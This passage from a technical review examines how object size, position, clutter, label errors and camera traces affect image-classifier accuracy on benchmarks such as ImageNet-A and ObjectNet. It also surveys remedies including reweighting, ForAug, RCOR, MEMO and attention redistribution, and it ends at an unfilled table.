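One remedy is to divide the horizontal displacement by the largest displacement possible for a box of that width. For the cropped teapot, this ratio is 0.305/0.348, or 88%, so the teapot is nearly as far to the right as it can go. If objects lay at random horizontal positions inside their images, the ratio would average 50%.

Fatima and colleagues found that objects in most ImageNet classes are highly centred and that objects fill about half the image on average. Toy shops score highest on both measures, volleyballs are the least centred, and balance beams are the smallest. The size estimate is based on bounding boxes, so it overstates the area of thin or slanting objects. It also averages the sizes of objects instead of adding them up. An image of five separate bananas that each fill 4% of the picture scores 4%, although together they fill 20%.

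The same team tested whether the label is easier to predict from the background when the object is small and off-centre. They used software to erase the object from each validation image, then ran ConvNeXt-Base on what was left. The model tended to be more accurate on classes with lower centredness and size scores. The correlation was weak, which the team expected because some classes are harder than others regardless of framing. It was strongest when they multiplied the two scores together.

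Fatima and colleagues take this as support for the idea that models rely more on spurious cues when objects are small and off-centre. A simpler explanation is that erasing a small object leaves more of the original background for the classifier to use. The result shows that the background can reveal the label for such classes, but not that the classifier uses the background when the object is present. Cropping an image to a small object during the audit may therefore remove helpful evidence as well as clutter.

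### Splitting the accuracy gap

The researcher next sorts the images in both sets into groups by framing, using the same cut-offs for both sets and choosing them before looking at any accuracies. This invented example has two groups.

| Framing | Ordinary set: share | Ordinary set: accuracy | OOD set: share | OOD set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and centred | 80% | 85% | 30% | 70% |
| Small or off-centre | 20% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
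| All images | 100% | 80% | 100% | 49% |

Some of the gap exists because the OOD set has more images from the harder group. To estimate this part, give the OOD set the ordinary set's mix and keep its own accuracies:

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64.

With matched framing, the model would score 64% instead of 49%. So 15 points of the 31-point gap come from the mix of framings, and the other 16 come from lower accuracy within each group.

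The calculation also works in reverse. Reweighting the ordinary set to the OOD mix gives 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 60 = 67.5. By this calculation, only 12.5 points of the gap come from the mix, and the other 18.5 come from differences within the groups.

Both calculations move half of the images from one group to the other, but they use different accuracy gaps. In the OOD set, the two groups differ in accuracy by 30 points, so moving half of the images lowers accuracy by 15 points. In the ordinary set, the gap is 25 points, so accuracy falls by 12.5. The extra 2.5 points arise because small or off-centre framing does more harm in the OOD set, perhaps because an object that is both unusual and small is especially hard to recognise. Framing and unfamiliarity jointly cause this difference, which can't be divided between them, so it is best to report both the 15-point and 12.5-point figures.

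The two calculations can disagree completely for a model that was used to choose the test images. ResNet-50 scores about zero on ImageNet-A in every framing group, and reweighting those scores still gives about zero, so the first calculation would attribute none of the model's accuracy gap to the framing mix. The second would still attribute several points to it, because it uses only the accuracies on ordinary images. A researcher should therefore run the split on models that had no part in choosing the images.

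Both calculations require each framing group to contain enough images from both sets. If the ordinary set has no objects smaller than 5% of the image, we cannot estimate the model's accuracy on ordinary objects of that size. With only ten ordinary images in the small group, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 15 points. The second calculation gives that group a weight of 0.7, so it contributes about 11 points of uncertainty to the total. With 1,000 images, that contribution falls to about one point.

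Finer groups match the framing more closely but contain fewer images. Differences in class can also distort the comparison, because classes differ in framing and in difficulty. If the OOD set contains many safety pins and the ordinary set many foxes, a difference between classes will look like an effect of object size. The researcher should compare only classes that occur in both sets and give each class the same weight in both.

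### A shared mix of framings

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more general version of this split. Instead of choosing one set's mix, they compare the two sets on a shared mix that favours whatever is common in both. If a kind of image *z* makes up a share *p*(*z*) of the first set and *q*(*z*) of the second, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

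*p*(*z*) × *q*(*z*) / (*p*(*z*) + *q*(*z*)).

An image type that is absent from either set gets a weight of zero, so the method compares accuracies only for image types found in both sets. In the example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.3 / 1.1 = 0.218 for large, centred objects and 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.156 for the rest. Scaled to add up to 100%, these weights give a shared mix of 58% and 42%. With this mix, the model scores 74.6% on ordinary images and 57.5% on OOD images.

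The gap then has three parts. Going from the ordinary mix to the shared mix accounts for 5.4 points, the difference between the two sets on the shared mix accounts for 17.1, and going from the shared mix to the OOD mix accounts for 8.5.

| Calculation | Due to the mix (points) | Within framing groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OOD set with the ordinary mix | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary set with the OOD mix | 12.5 | 18.5 |
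| Shared mix | 5.4 + 8.5 = 13.9 | 17.1 |

Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two mix terms is somewhat arbitrary, so their sum is safer to use. They also list other definitions of the shared mix and report that the choice made little difference to their conclusions. Here, weighting each group by the smaller of its two shares gives 14 and 17 points.

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need groups. A researcher can train a small classifier to guess, from an object's size and position alone, whether an image came from the ordinary set or the OOD set. If the sets contain equal numbers of images, each image's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the other set. Images that could have come from either set therefore count more than images with framing typical of their own set. The method also includes a formula for sets of unequal size and a way to calculate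 confidence intervals.

None of these calculations shows that framing *caused* its share of the gap. In one example, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census records, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between people's recorded characteristics and their employment. After they added education and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The 17 points within framing groups could likewise come from something unmeasured. The mix term has the same weakness if small objects also tend to be, say, darker.

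Once the researcher knows the framing groups, the simplest way to remove their effect is to reweight the score and publish it beside the original. Reweighting makes the score less precise. To give 1,000 OOD images the ordinary mix of framings, the researcher counts each of the 300 images with a large, centred object 2.67 times and each of the others 0.29 times. The resulting score is about as precise as one from 456 equally weighted images.

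Recropping the photographs changes the framing directly, with every image still counting equally. Li and colleagues did this for ImageNet-A-Plus by trimming the backgrounds. Discarding images according to a model's mistakes is riskier because it can also select for wrong labels, as happened with the filter for ImageNet-Hard.

### Clutter, wrong labels and cameras

Images with small labelled objects tend to be more cluttered because they have more room for other things. To separate the effects of size and clutter, the researcher can use the same detector to count the other objects in each image, then compare images in which the labelled object is the same size but the count differs. If accuracy falls as the count rises, clutter has an effect beyond that of size. The detector will undercount tiny objects, so a hand-checked sample is useful here too.

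Wrong labels can look almost exactly like a framing effect. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong for large, centred objects and 20% for the others, because annotators overlooked small objects or labelled something else in the image. A model that recognises every object would score 95% and 80% on the two groups. With the mixes from the example above, it would score 92% on the ordinary set and 84.5% on the OOD set. The entire 7.5-point gap would be attributed to the mix, even though the model made no mistakes.

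In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people mark what is unusual about each ImageNet validation image, for example that another object is prominent. They compared the original labels with corrected ones from earlier work and found that the original labels were least reliable for the same kinds of image on which models do worst. They suggest this may explain the models' weaknesses. An audit should therefore relabel a random sample from each framing group, without showing the annotators any model's answers, and repeat the split on the images with correct labels.

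The camera is a less obvious possible source of framing effects. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and saved. They covered the middle 95% of each image, leaving a thin border in which the encoders could recognise almost nothing, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to identify the camera's maker. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

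To test whether these traces affect recognition, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder received one photograph and had to find its partner among many others. Every encoder did worse when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. One fell from almost perfect accuracy to below 85%. CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive.

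ObjectNet's photographs all come from workers' phones, while ImageNet's come from many kinds of camera. The camera affects framing directly, because a wide-angle lens makes an object smaller in the picture from the same distance, and people usually hold a phone upright.

Even so, camera traces probably explain little of ObjectNet's accuracy drop. Ramos and colleagues also classified ImageNet pictures by finding the most similar training images. When all the training images had one level of file compression and the test image had another, accuracy was only slightly lower than with matching compression. For some encoders, accuracy fell a lot when the test image's compression matched only training images of the wrong classes. A change in compression therefore did little harm when it was the same for every class, as phone use is in ObjectNet. This argument is only suggestive, because the experiment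 did not vary the camera.

A researcher can check whether compression affects the results by saving both sets at the same size and quality and running the model again. Many image files also record the camera, so the researcher can compare phones with other cameras within one framing group. If the files don't record it, the researcher could photograph some objects with two cameras from the same spot, as Ramos and colleagues did.

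### Describing the framing of existing photographs

An audit of existing photographs cannot rule out every unmeasured difference. The alternative is a test set in which the researcher knows or controls the framing from the start. Of these test sets, ImageNet-X gives the researcher the least control but is the most realistic, because it adds descriptions to photographs without changing them.

A trained annotator compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class, which were those a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence, and ticked any of 16 factors that made the image different. Annotators ticked "smaller" for 2,866 images, meaning that the object occupies only a small part of the scene, and "larger" for 390, meaning that it dominates the image. They also annotated 12,000 training images.

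The "pose" category in the validation images covers both objects that are turned differently and objects that lie elsewhere in the frame, so position has no category of its own. Annotators ticked "pose" for about 80% of the images. The team therefore chose one main factor per image by comparing the ticked factors with the annotator's written description, which left 15,031 images with pose as their main factor. This group still includes both rotated chairs in the middle of the frame and upright chairs in the corner.

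Youbi Idrissi and colleagues summarise a model's weakness for a factor by its error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

A model that is right on 80% of all images and 70% of those with small objects has an error ratio of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Across many models, error ratios were highest for texture, shape, an unusual subtype of the class, another object in front, and several objects in the picture. They were relatively low for "pose" and "larger", and "smaller" was among neither the highest nor the lowest. The high error ratio for several objects supports the critics' concern about clutter, though the problem with labels may weaken this evidence.

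The clearest result about size comes from training ResNet-50s with random resized cropping and varying the minimum crop area from 8% of the photograph (the usual value) to 100% (no cropping). Allowing smaller crops made the networks relatively better on images marked for pose and for partly visible objects, but relatively worse on those marked "smaller". This fits Touvron and colleagues' finding that random crops enlarge objects during training, so the network is trained on fewer small ones.

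ImageNet-X loses no realism because its photographs are unaltered. However, the factors occur together in the same images, and each image had only one annotator. "Smaller" means smaller than in three pictures that were easy for a ResNet-50, so the label gives little information about how much of the image the object fills.

### Editing the photographs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, changed the framing of real photographs. (This is a different team from the one that drew boxes for ImageNet-A.) They started with 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes and made 11 altered versions of each. To change an animal's size or position, they

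1. cut it out along its outline,
2. filled the hole with scenery,
3. scaled or moved the animal, and
4. used a diffusion model to blend it into the background.

In the resized versions, the animal keeps its original midpoint and fills 10%, 8% or 5% of the pixels, or as much of the image as possible without being cut off. For the position test, the team moved the animal in the 5% version to a random place, since a large animal has little room to move. The position column therefore includes the effect of size, and the effect of position alone is the additional loss compared with the 5% version.

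| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Loss at 10% size (points) | Loss at 5% size (points) | Loss at 5%, random position (points) | Added by moving (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7 | 7.3 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B | 95.4 | 4.0 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 80.0 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 28.9 | 3.6 |

Across all 16 models in the main comparison, shrinking the animal to 5% lowered scores by about 18 points on average, and moving it to a random place lowered them by another 3 to 5.5. This agrees well with the tests on pasted objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, where size also mattered much more than position for most networks. A random place is often near the middle, so the drop from moving the animal would probably be larger in a corner. Anyone using these images should also avoid the standard crop, which could cut off an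 animal near the edge.

The same dataset has a clutter test that leaves the animal unchanged. Making the background's texture more complex lowered the 16 models' scores by about 9 points on average. But making it simpler also lowered them by about 6.5, presumably because any new background removes familiar scenery. Only the difference of 2 to 3 points is good evidence that complexity itself lowers scores. Complex texture also differs somewhat from a table full of other objects.

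Editing can lower accuracy by leaving flaws in the image. To measure this, Li, Chen and colleagues ran photographs through the diffusion process without asking for any change. ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points, ConvNeXt-B 0.7 and zero-shot CLIP 4.9. These losses are small compared with the effect of shrinking the animal to 5%, but CLIP's loss is larger than the effect of moving the animal. The position effect is measured by comparing two edited images, so most of the loss from editing should cancel out.

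The team also compared its edited images with ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's features. The distance was 15.6 for edits with random backgrounds and 35.0 for ImageNet-9, which uses cut-and-paste. The edits are therefore fairly realistic, but only for the kind of picture the team chose. The team used only animals, partly to avoid messy backgrounds, and every image needed an accurate outline. Household objects on crowded shelves, which matter for ObjectNet, would be harder to edit.

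### Rendering scenes from scratch

Rendering gives researchers complete control over the contents and framing of an image. *PUG* (2023) places 3D models of objects in virtual scenes and renders them with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Its PUG: ImageNet dataset contains 88,328 images of 724 models from 151 ImageNet classes. The images vary one factor at a time, such as object size (seven values), background (64 values) or camera angle, so a change in accuracy can be traced to a single factor.

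Averaged over the seven sizes, ResNet-50 scored 35.7%, compared with 81.5% on ImageNet's validation images. Much of this 46-point drop probably comes from the rendered objects and scenes rather than from size, because the same network scored 38.1% on the images that vary how far the camera turns sideways. The average doesn't show whether accuracy falls steadily as objects shrink.

Comparing models is more informative because they all receive the same images. A Swin transformer scored 52.9% on the rendered images that vary size, and a ViT-Base network scored 33.0%, although the ViT was slightly better on ImageNet (84.3% against 83.6%). The Swin also led on every other factor, so its advantage is not specific to size. *PUG* found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these factors.

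A second set, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. It is suitable for training as well as testing, so researchers can leave a size out of training and then test the model on it. A ResNet-50 trained on medium-sized animals recognised small and large ones well, while one trained only on small animals did worse on the larger ones. Larger animals show more detail, so familiarity with a size must also matter.

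A third set, PUG: SPAR, places one or two animals on the left, right, top or bottom of a scene. When vision-language models had to choose between "left" and "right" for a single animal, they were correct 47% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. This tests whether a model can name a position, but a model that confuses left with right may still recognise an elephant equally well on both sides. Comparing how often the model names the animal correctly in each place would measure position dependence.

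Rendering loses the most realism of the three approaches. It is best for comparing conditions within the rendered set, and an effect found there still needs to be confirmed on photographs.

### Photographing objects in assigned positions

Real photographs taken for the purpose can also have controlled framing. A new version of ObjectNet could place the box on the worker's screen at a random position and size and ask the worker to fill it with the object. The software would have to choose the position and size independently of the room, rotation and camera angle, or the framing would again vary with them.

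Posed photographs are still fairly realistic, since the object, light and background are all real. But as Li, Chen and colleagues point out about ObjectNet, they also differ from ImageNet in ways other than the controlled factor, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in performance. The solution is to have the same worker photograph the same object at least twice, once large and centred and once as assigned. The first photograph then replaces ImageNet as the baseline, since it shares the same home, camera and label as the assigned one.

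Pairs also reduce the number of photographs needed. Suppose the model is about 60% accurate and the researcher wants to detect a position effect of 3 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Using different objects in the two positions takes about 2,100 photographs for each position. If the same objects appear in both positions, and the model gets exactly one of the two photographs right for 15% of them, about 660 pairs are enough. Barbu and colleagues discarded nearly half of the photographs they received, so a researcher should plan to collect about twice as many as the test needs.

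## Training and test-time methods that reduce dependence on framing

Reweighting or recropping a test set corrects the measurement without changing the model. Engineers can also change the model so that it handles small and off-centre objects better. This helps users, but it also raises the model's scores on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet even if the model recognises unusual objects no better than before. In the earlier approximation, accuracy ≈ *f* × *r*, raising the share of objects found (*f*) from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the score from 20% to 30% while *r* stays at 0.4.

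To show that a method reduces position dependence, researchers have to place the same objects in the middle and near the edge, and compare the accuracy gap with and without the method. The result can depend on whether they measure the gap in percentage points or relative to accuracy in the middle. If a method raises accuracy from 20% to 40% in the middle and from 10% to 28% near the edge, the gap grows from 10 points to 12, but falls from 50% to 30% of the accuracy in the middle.

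### Heavier augmentation and training on the hard cases

The usual remedy for a model that performs poorly on varied images is to augment its training images more heavily. Fatima and colleagues tested their ResNet-50s, trained with and without heavy augmentation, on objects against their own backgrounds and against random ones.

| Position and background | 56 px: plain (%) | 56 px: heavy (%) | 112 px: plain (%) | 112 px: heavy (%) |
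|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, own | 38.6 | 49.1 | 65.9 | 72.9 |
| Corner, own | 32.5 | 38.5 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Centre, random | 8.7 | 13.2 | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| Corner, random | 7.0 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

Heavy augmentation improves accuracy whenever the object keeps its own background, but lowers it when the object is in the corner of a random background. For a 112-pixel object in the corner, changing the background lowers the plain network's accuracy by 18 points and the augmented network's by 32. The augmented network therefore seems to rely more on the background, possibly because heavy augmentation often hides part of the object and so makes the background more useful for predicting the label. The experiment does not test this explanation, and such training recipes often differ in other ways too, such as training length.

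Fatima and colleagues also tried methods designed for spurious cues. These methods divide the images into groups, such as sea lions near water and sea lions away from it, and aim to raise accuracy on the group where it is lowest. The team sorted its twelve combinations of size, position and background into easy (objects of 84 or 112 pixels on their own backgrounds), hard (objects of 56 or 84 pixels on random backgrounds) and medium (the rest). They then trained a ResNet-50 further on 400 pasted images per class, 320 of them easy, to imitate ImageNet's shortage of hard cases.

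They compared this plain fine-tuning with two group methods. Just Train Twice finds the training images that a first model gets wrong and repeats them in a second round of training. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from every group. The bottom row of the table shows the average of the team's detailed results for plain fine-tuning on equal numbers of images from every group.

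| Training | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.4 | 48.5 | 16.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning, mostly easy images | 74.8 | 66.7 | 57.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.5 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning, equal groups | 75.1 | 68.5 | 62.2 |

The group robustness methods help little or make results worse. Just Train Twice does worse than plain fine-tuning in every category, and Deep Feature Reweighting gains 2 points on the hard images but loses about as much on the easy ones. Most of the improvement comes from including a modest number of hard images in ordinary training.

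Balanced fine-tuning also reduced the network's dependence on framing. For 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, the gap between centre and corner fell from 5.1 points to 0.1. The gap between 112-pixel and 56-pixel objects in the centre fell from 44 points to 21. But the test images used the same two positions, three sizes and pasted boxes as the training images. A network could do well on them by learning to find a rectangle with sharp edges, which would not help on a photograph.

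### Recombining objects and backgrounds

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to all of ImageNet, with outlined objects instead of boxes and many more positions. The method, also called ForAug, has five steps.

1. A segmentation program searches each training photograph for the labelled object, using the class name and a broader term ("sorrel", a type of "horse"), and proposes up to three outlines.
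2. For each outline, software cuts out the object and fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. Six existing classifiers help to choose the best outline. They should recognise the cut-out on a grey background and find little sign of the class in the filled-in scene.
4. During training, software pastes each cut-out at a random position on a background from any class. Its size lies roughly between the share of the picture it filled originally and the share filled by the object that the new background used to contain.
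5. The result goes through the usual augmentation. Some training images remain unaltered originals, and their share grows as training proceeds.

The first three steps take about 30 hours for ImageNet on a machine with eight GPUs. Pasting then slows each training iteration by only about 1%.

Removing the original object from the background was essential. A small vision transformer trained on cut-outs pasted onto ordinary photographs, which still showed their own objects, reached only 43.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing those objects and filling in the gaps raised accuracy to 68.7%, and mixing in unaltered images raised it to 81.2%, compared with 79.1% without ForAug. Implausible scenes did not reduce accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes, the same network did better with backgrounds from all classes (77.5%) than with backgrounds from the object's own class (75.5%).

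To measure position dependence, Nauen and colleagues shrank the object, placed it in each cell of a three-by-three grid, and calculated

position loss = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the middle cell).

They call this quantity the model's "center bias". A value of 20% means that a model loses, on average, a fifth of its correct answers when the object is off-center.

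| Network | ImageNet: without ForAug (%) | ImageNet: with ForAug (%) | Position loss: without (%) | Position loss: with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 77.6 | 81.1 | 23.2 | 16.9 |
| ViT-L | 75.3 | 79.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Swin-Ti | 77.9 | 79.7 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| DeiT-S | 80.1 | 80.0 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9 | 81.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

ForAug removes about a third of the position loss in most of these networks, but almost none in DeiT-S and DeiT-B. The DeiT networks have the same designs as the ViTs but a stronger training recipe, which includes random resized cropping. The other networks used a simpler crop. Part of ForAug's benefit may therefore come from variation in size and position that the simpler recipe lacks. However, the largest DeiT's position loss still fell from 19.2% to 16.0%.

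Heavy augmentation evidently does not always cause the harm that Fatima and colleagues saw in ResNet-50. In the same comparison, without ForAug, DeiT-S scored 59.4% on their 112-pixel objects in the corner of a random background, while the more lightly augmented ViT-S scored 51.1%.

Nauen and colleagues made the images in their grid test the same way as the ForAug training images. A network trained on ForAug therefore has an advantage in every cell, which can lower the position loss even if the gap in points stays the same. Their results on Fatima and colleagues' images are a useful check because another team chose the sizes, positions and pasting method. With 56-pixel objects on random backgrounds, ForAug raised ViT-B's accuracy from 14.0% to 26.5% in the centre and from 11.9% to 22.8% in the corner. The gap grew from 2.1 to 3.7 points but fell slightly as a share of centre accuracy, from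 15% to 14%.

Nauen and colleagues write that the gap in points shrinks for almost all models and sizes. In their figures for the smallest objects on random backgrounds, it grew in six of ten networks, though often by very little, while the share of correct answers lost fell in all ten. On the objects' own backgrounds, the gap in points shrank in nine of the ten. The evidence supports an uneven reduction in position dependence and a larger general improvement on pasted objects.

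To isolate the effect of placement, the team trained a small transformer on TinyImageNet with ForAug several times, changing only where the pasted objects tended to lie.

| Objects in training | Tested near the borders (%) | Tested near the middle (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 60.5 | 63.1 | 2.6 |
| ForAug, mostly near the middle | 77.2 | 79.7 | 2.5 |
| ForAug, spread evenly | 79.5 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
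| ForAug, mostly near the borders | 79.3 | 79.1 | −0.2 |

ForAug with centred objects leaves the gap unchanged, but spreading the objects out closes most of it. This is good evidence that placement itself matters, although differences of one or two points between single settings could partly be chance. The table also shows that placement explains little of ForAug's total benefit. Even with centred objects, ForAug gains about 17 points, which must come from the varied backgrounds, the varied sizes, or familiarity with pasted pictures.

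ForAug also helped with small objects. With objects centred on random backgrounds, ViT-B's accuracy on 56-pixel objects was 30% of its accuracy on 112-pixel objects without ForAug and 40% with it. Replacing a centred 112-pixel object's own background with a random one lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 18.4 points without ForAug and 10.0 with it. For a 56-pixel object, the drop was 23.9 points in both cases. Nauen and colleagues also tested CounterAnimal, a set of unaltered photographs of animals in common and unusual surroundings. ForAug narrowed the transformers' accuracy gap between common and unusual surroundings, mostly by raising accuracy in the unusual ones, so the benefit extends to unaltered photographs.

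With ForAug, ViT-B gained 16 points on ImageNet-A. Better handling of small objects probably contributed, but we can't tell how much from the benchmark score alone. ViT-B also gained 11.2 points on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to ordinary ImageNet photographs. These corruptions mostly leave the framing unchanged, so ForAug must also improve something else, which may account for part of the gain on ImageNet-A.

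### Shifting images and joining their edges

Szabó and Horváth considered remedies that need no outlines. The simplest is to run the network on the inner part of the image and use the real pixels around it instead of padding. This removes the edge effect, but the network never classifies what lies in the outer band.

They also retrained networks on photographs with random wrap-around shifts of up to a quarter of the width and height. The shifts of only a few pixels that engineers often use in training would probably not be enough. In Szabó and Horváth's experiments with handwritten digits, errors near the edge rose sharply when the training digits stayed within the central 60% of the image. Errors rose in the outermost band even when the digits stayed within the central 80%, so training objects need to reach the edge.

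Their third remedy changes the padding so that a filter extending past one edge of the image reads pixels from the opposite edge instead of zeros.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary ImageNet photographs (%) | 100 photographs shifted to the edge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.1 | 5 |
| Trained on shifted photographs | 66.8 | 61 |
| Joined edges | 71.8 | 65 |

Joining the image edges barely reduced performance on ordinary photographs, while training on shifted photographs reduced it by over 5 points, perhaps because many shifts cut the object in two.

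The gain from 5% to 65% is limited evidence of how the network would handle real photographs, because the test images were shifted with wrap-around. The padding joins opposite edges of the image, so such a shift can change the network's answer only through subsampling, and a high score is therefore expected. In a real photograph with a teapot at its left edge, the filters there would mix the teapot with scenery from the right. Pasting objects onto intact backgrounds would be a better test of both retrained networks.

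### Locating the object before naming it

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and gives it a better-framed image. Earlier tests on ImageNet-A did this with detectors trained on ImageNet's own bounding boxes. RCOR, the method Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) present in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, uses a newer detector, OWLv2, which can locate anything that looks like an object without knowing its class. RCOR also uses the whole image, because the background is sometimes the best evidence.

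1. The detector draws boxes and gives each an objectness score *w*. RCOR keeps the box with the highest score and any other box scoring above 0.2.
2. The classifier labels the contents of each box, with a confidence *p*.
3. RCOR selects the box with the highest *w* × *p*.
4. The classifier also labels the whole image, with a confidence *p*(whole). RCOR uses the answer from the selected box if

*w* × *p* > *w*(max) × *p*(whole),

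where *w*(max) is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise it uses the answer for the whole image.

Suppose a garden chair has an objectness of 0.6 and a fox behind it has 0.4. The classifier is 30% confident about the chair and 80% confident about the fox, so the products are 0.18 and 0.32, and RCOR selects the fox. It then compares the fox's score with the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole image, multiplied by the highest objectness, 0.6. If the whole-image label is "chair" with 45% confidence, its score is 0.27 and RCOR keeps the fox. At 60% confidence, the score is 0.36 and RCOR uses the whole-image label instead. When the selected box also has the highest objectness, both weights are the same, so RCOR uses the more confident label.

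Janouskova and colleagues tested RCOR with SigLIP 2 and with ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a small convolutional network. The table's last column gives accuracy on CounterAnimal's animals in unusual surroundings.

| Classifier and input | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Unusual surroundings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole image | 82.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| ConvNeXt, ordinary centre crop | 82.9 | 13.8 | 37.5 | 76.7 |
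| ConvNeXt, selected box | 82.2 | 30.0 | 39.3 | 77.6 |
| ConvNeXt, RCOR | 83.4 | 25.6 | 37.9 | 77.7 |
| SigLIP 2, whole image | 82.1 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| SigLIP 2, selected box | 77.2 | 64.6 | 59.4 | 83.0 |
| SigLIP 2, RCOR | 82.4 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 84.3 |

An ordinary centre crop gives ConvNeXt 11.8 of the 12.2 points it gains from RCOR on ObjectNet. The crop uses no detector and depends entirely on the objects being near the middle, so exploiting the dataset's centre bias is enough to get most of RCOR's gain there. Locating the object matters more on ImageNet-A, where the crop gives only 3.4 of RCOR's 15.3 points, presumably because it enlarges the many small objects very little.

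Combining the two answers lowers accuracy when the background is misleading. On Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog images whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on object crops scored 96.4% with the selected box and 91.9% with the combination. The combination helps more when the boxes are unreliable. On Hard ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with very informative backgrounds, SigLIP 2 scored 74.4% on whole images, 57.3% on the selected boxes and 73.1% with RCOR. When the team gave the detector the true label, the combined answers were more accurate on this set than those from the whole image, so badly chosen boxes seem to be the main problem. Janouskova and colleagues also report that poor localisation prevented gains with very large supervised models.

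RCOR's benchmark scores are not broken down by object size or position. The classifier remains as dependent on framing as before unless engineers also fine-tune it on crops. The complete system is probably less dependent because it can enlarge and centre any object the detector finds, but the detector may miss small objects more often. Testing RCOR on pasted objects would show how much dependence remains.

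### Adjusting the network to each image

MEMO briefly adjusts a classifier for each test image, without using the image's label. The original version makes 16 altered copies of the image by chaining operations such as rotation and colour distortion. Taesiri and colleagues replaced these operations with random zooms, using the random resized cropping common in training.

1. Make 16 random crops of the test image and enlarge each to the network's input size.
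2. Run the network on all of them and average the 16 sets of class probabilities.
3. Calculate the entropy of the average, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is low when the crops agree on one confident answer.
4. Change the network's weights slightly to lower the entropy.
5. Run the changed network on the original image and use its answer.

If the average prediction across the crops is 50% "pug" and 50% "toaster", the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33, whichever label gets the 90%. The method favors agreement among the crops but cannot check whether the label they agree on is correct, so if most of them show the kitchen, the adjustment can strengthen the wrong answer.

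Across three ResNet-50s and five test sets, MEMO with random zooms raised average accuracy by 2.79 points over the unadjusted networks. The original MEMO raised it by 2.51, so the zooms added only 0.28. On ImageNet-A they added 1.10 points on average, mostly because one network rose from 11.21% to 13.61%. The plain ResNet-50 rose from 0.83% to 1.31%. On drawings and other renditions of objects, the zooms were slightly worse on average than the original operations.

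The blind centre zoom took a ResNet-50 to 14.58% on ImageNet-A. MEMO probably gains much less because its final answer comes from the original image, where the object is no larger than before. Taesiri and colleagues show heat maps in which the network's attention moves from a kitchen appliance to a pug after the adjustment. These are three selected examples, and the team did not test whether accuracy depends less on an object's position or size, so the evidence for MEMO with zooms is a slightly higher score.

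### Redirecting CLIP's attention

Chew and colleagues tried two ways to make CLIP-type models more sensitive to off-centre objects, neither of which requires training. In the first, a detector finds the objects in the picture and software draws a red box around each. For the off-centre toy dog, a red circle brought "dog" back into the list of top words, but with a weight of only 0.005, compared with 0.034 when the dog was in the middle.

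The second, attention redistribution, works inside the last layer of models that have a summary token. Let *A*(0, *j*) be the attention that the summary token gives to patch *j*, and *A*(0, 0) the attention it gives to itself. The method sets *A*(0, 0) to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

new *A*(0, *j*) = *A*(0, *j*) / (*A*(0, 1) + … + *A*(0, *N*)),

where *N* is the number of patches. If the summary token gave 40% of its attention to itself, each patch now gets 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much as before. A central patch that had three times the attention of an edge patch still has three times as much. The method can therefore help an off-centre object only by reducing the influence of what the token had already collected in earlier layers.

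The table gives the accuracy gap between central and off-centre objects on two tests. What'sUp images show household objects on or around furniture, and GRID images show one small picture on a plain texture.

| Model | What'sUp: unaltered | What'sUp: red boxes | What'sUp: redistribution | GRID: unaltered | GRID: red boxes | GRID: redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
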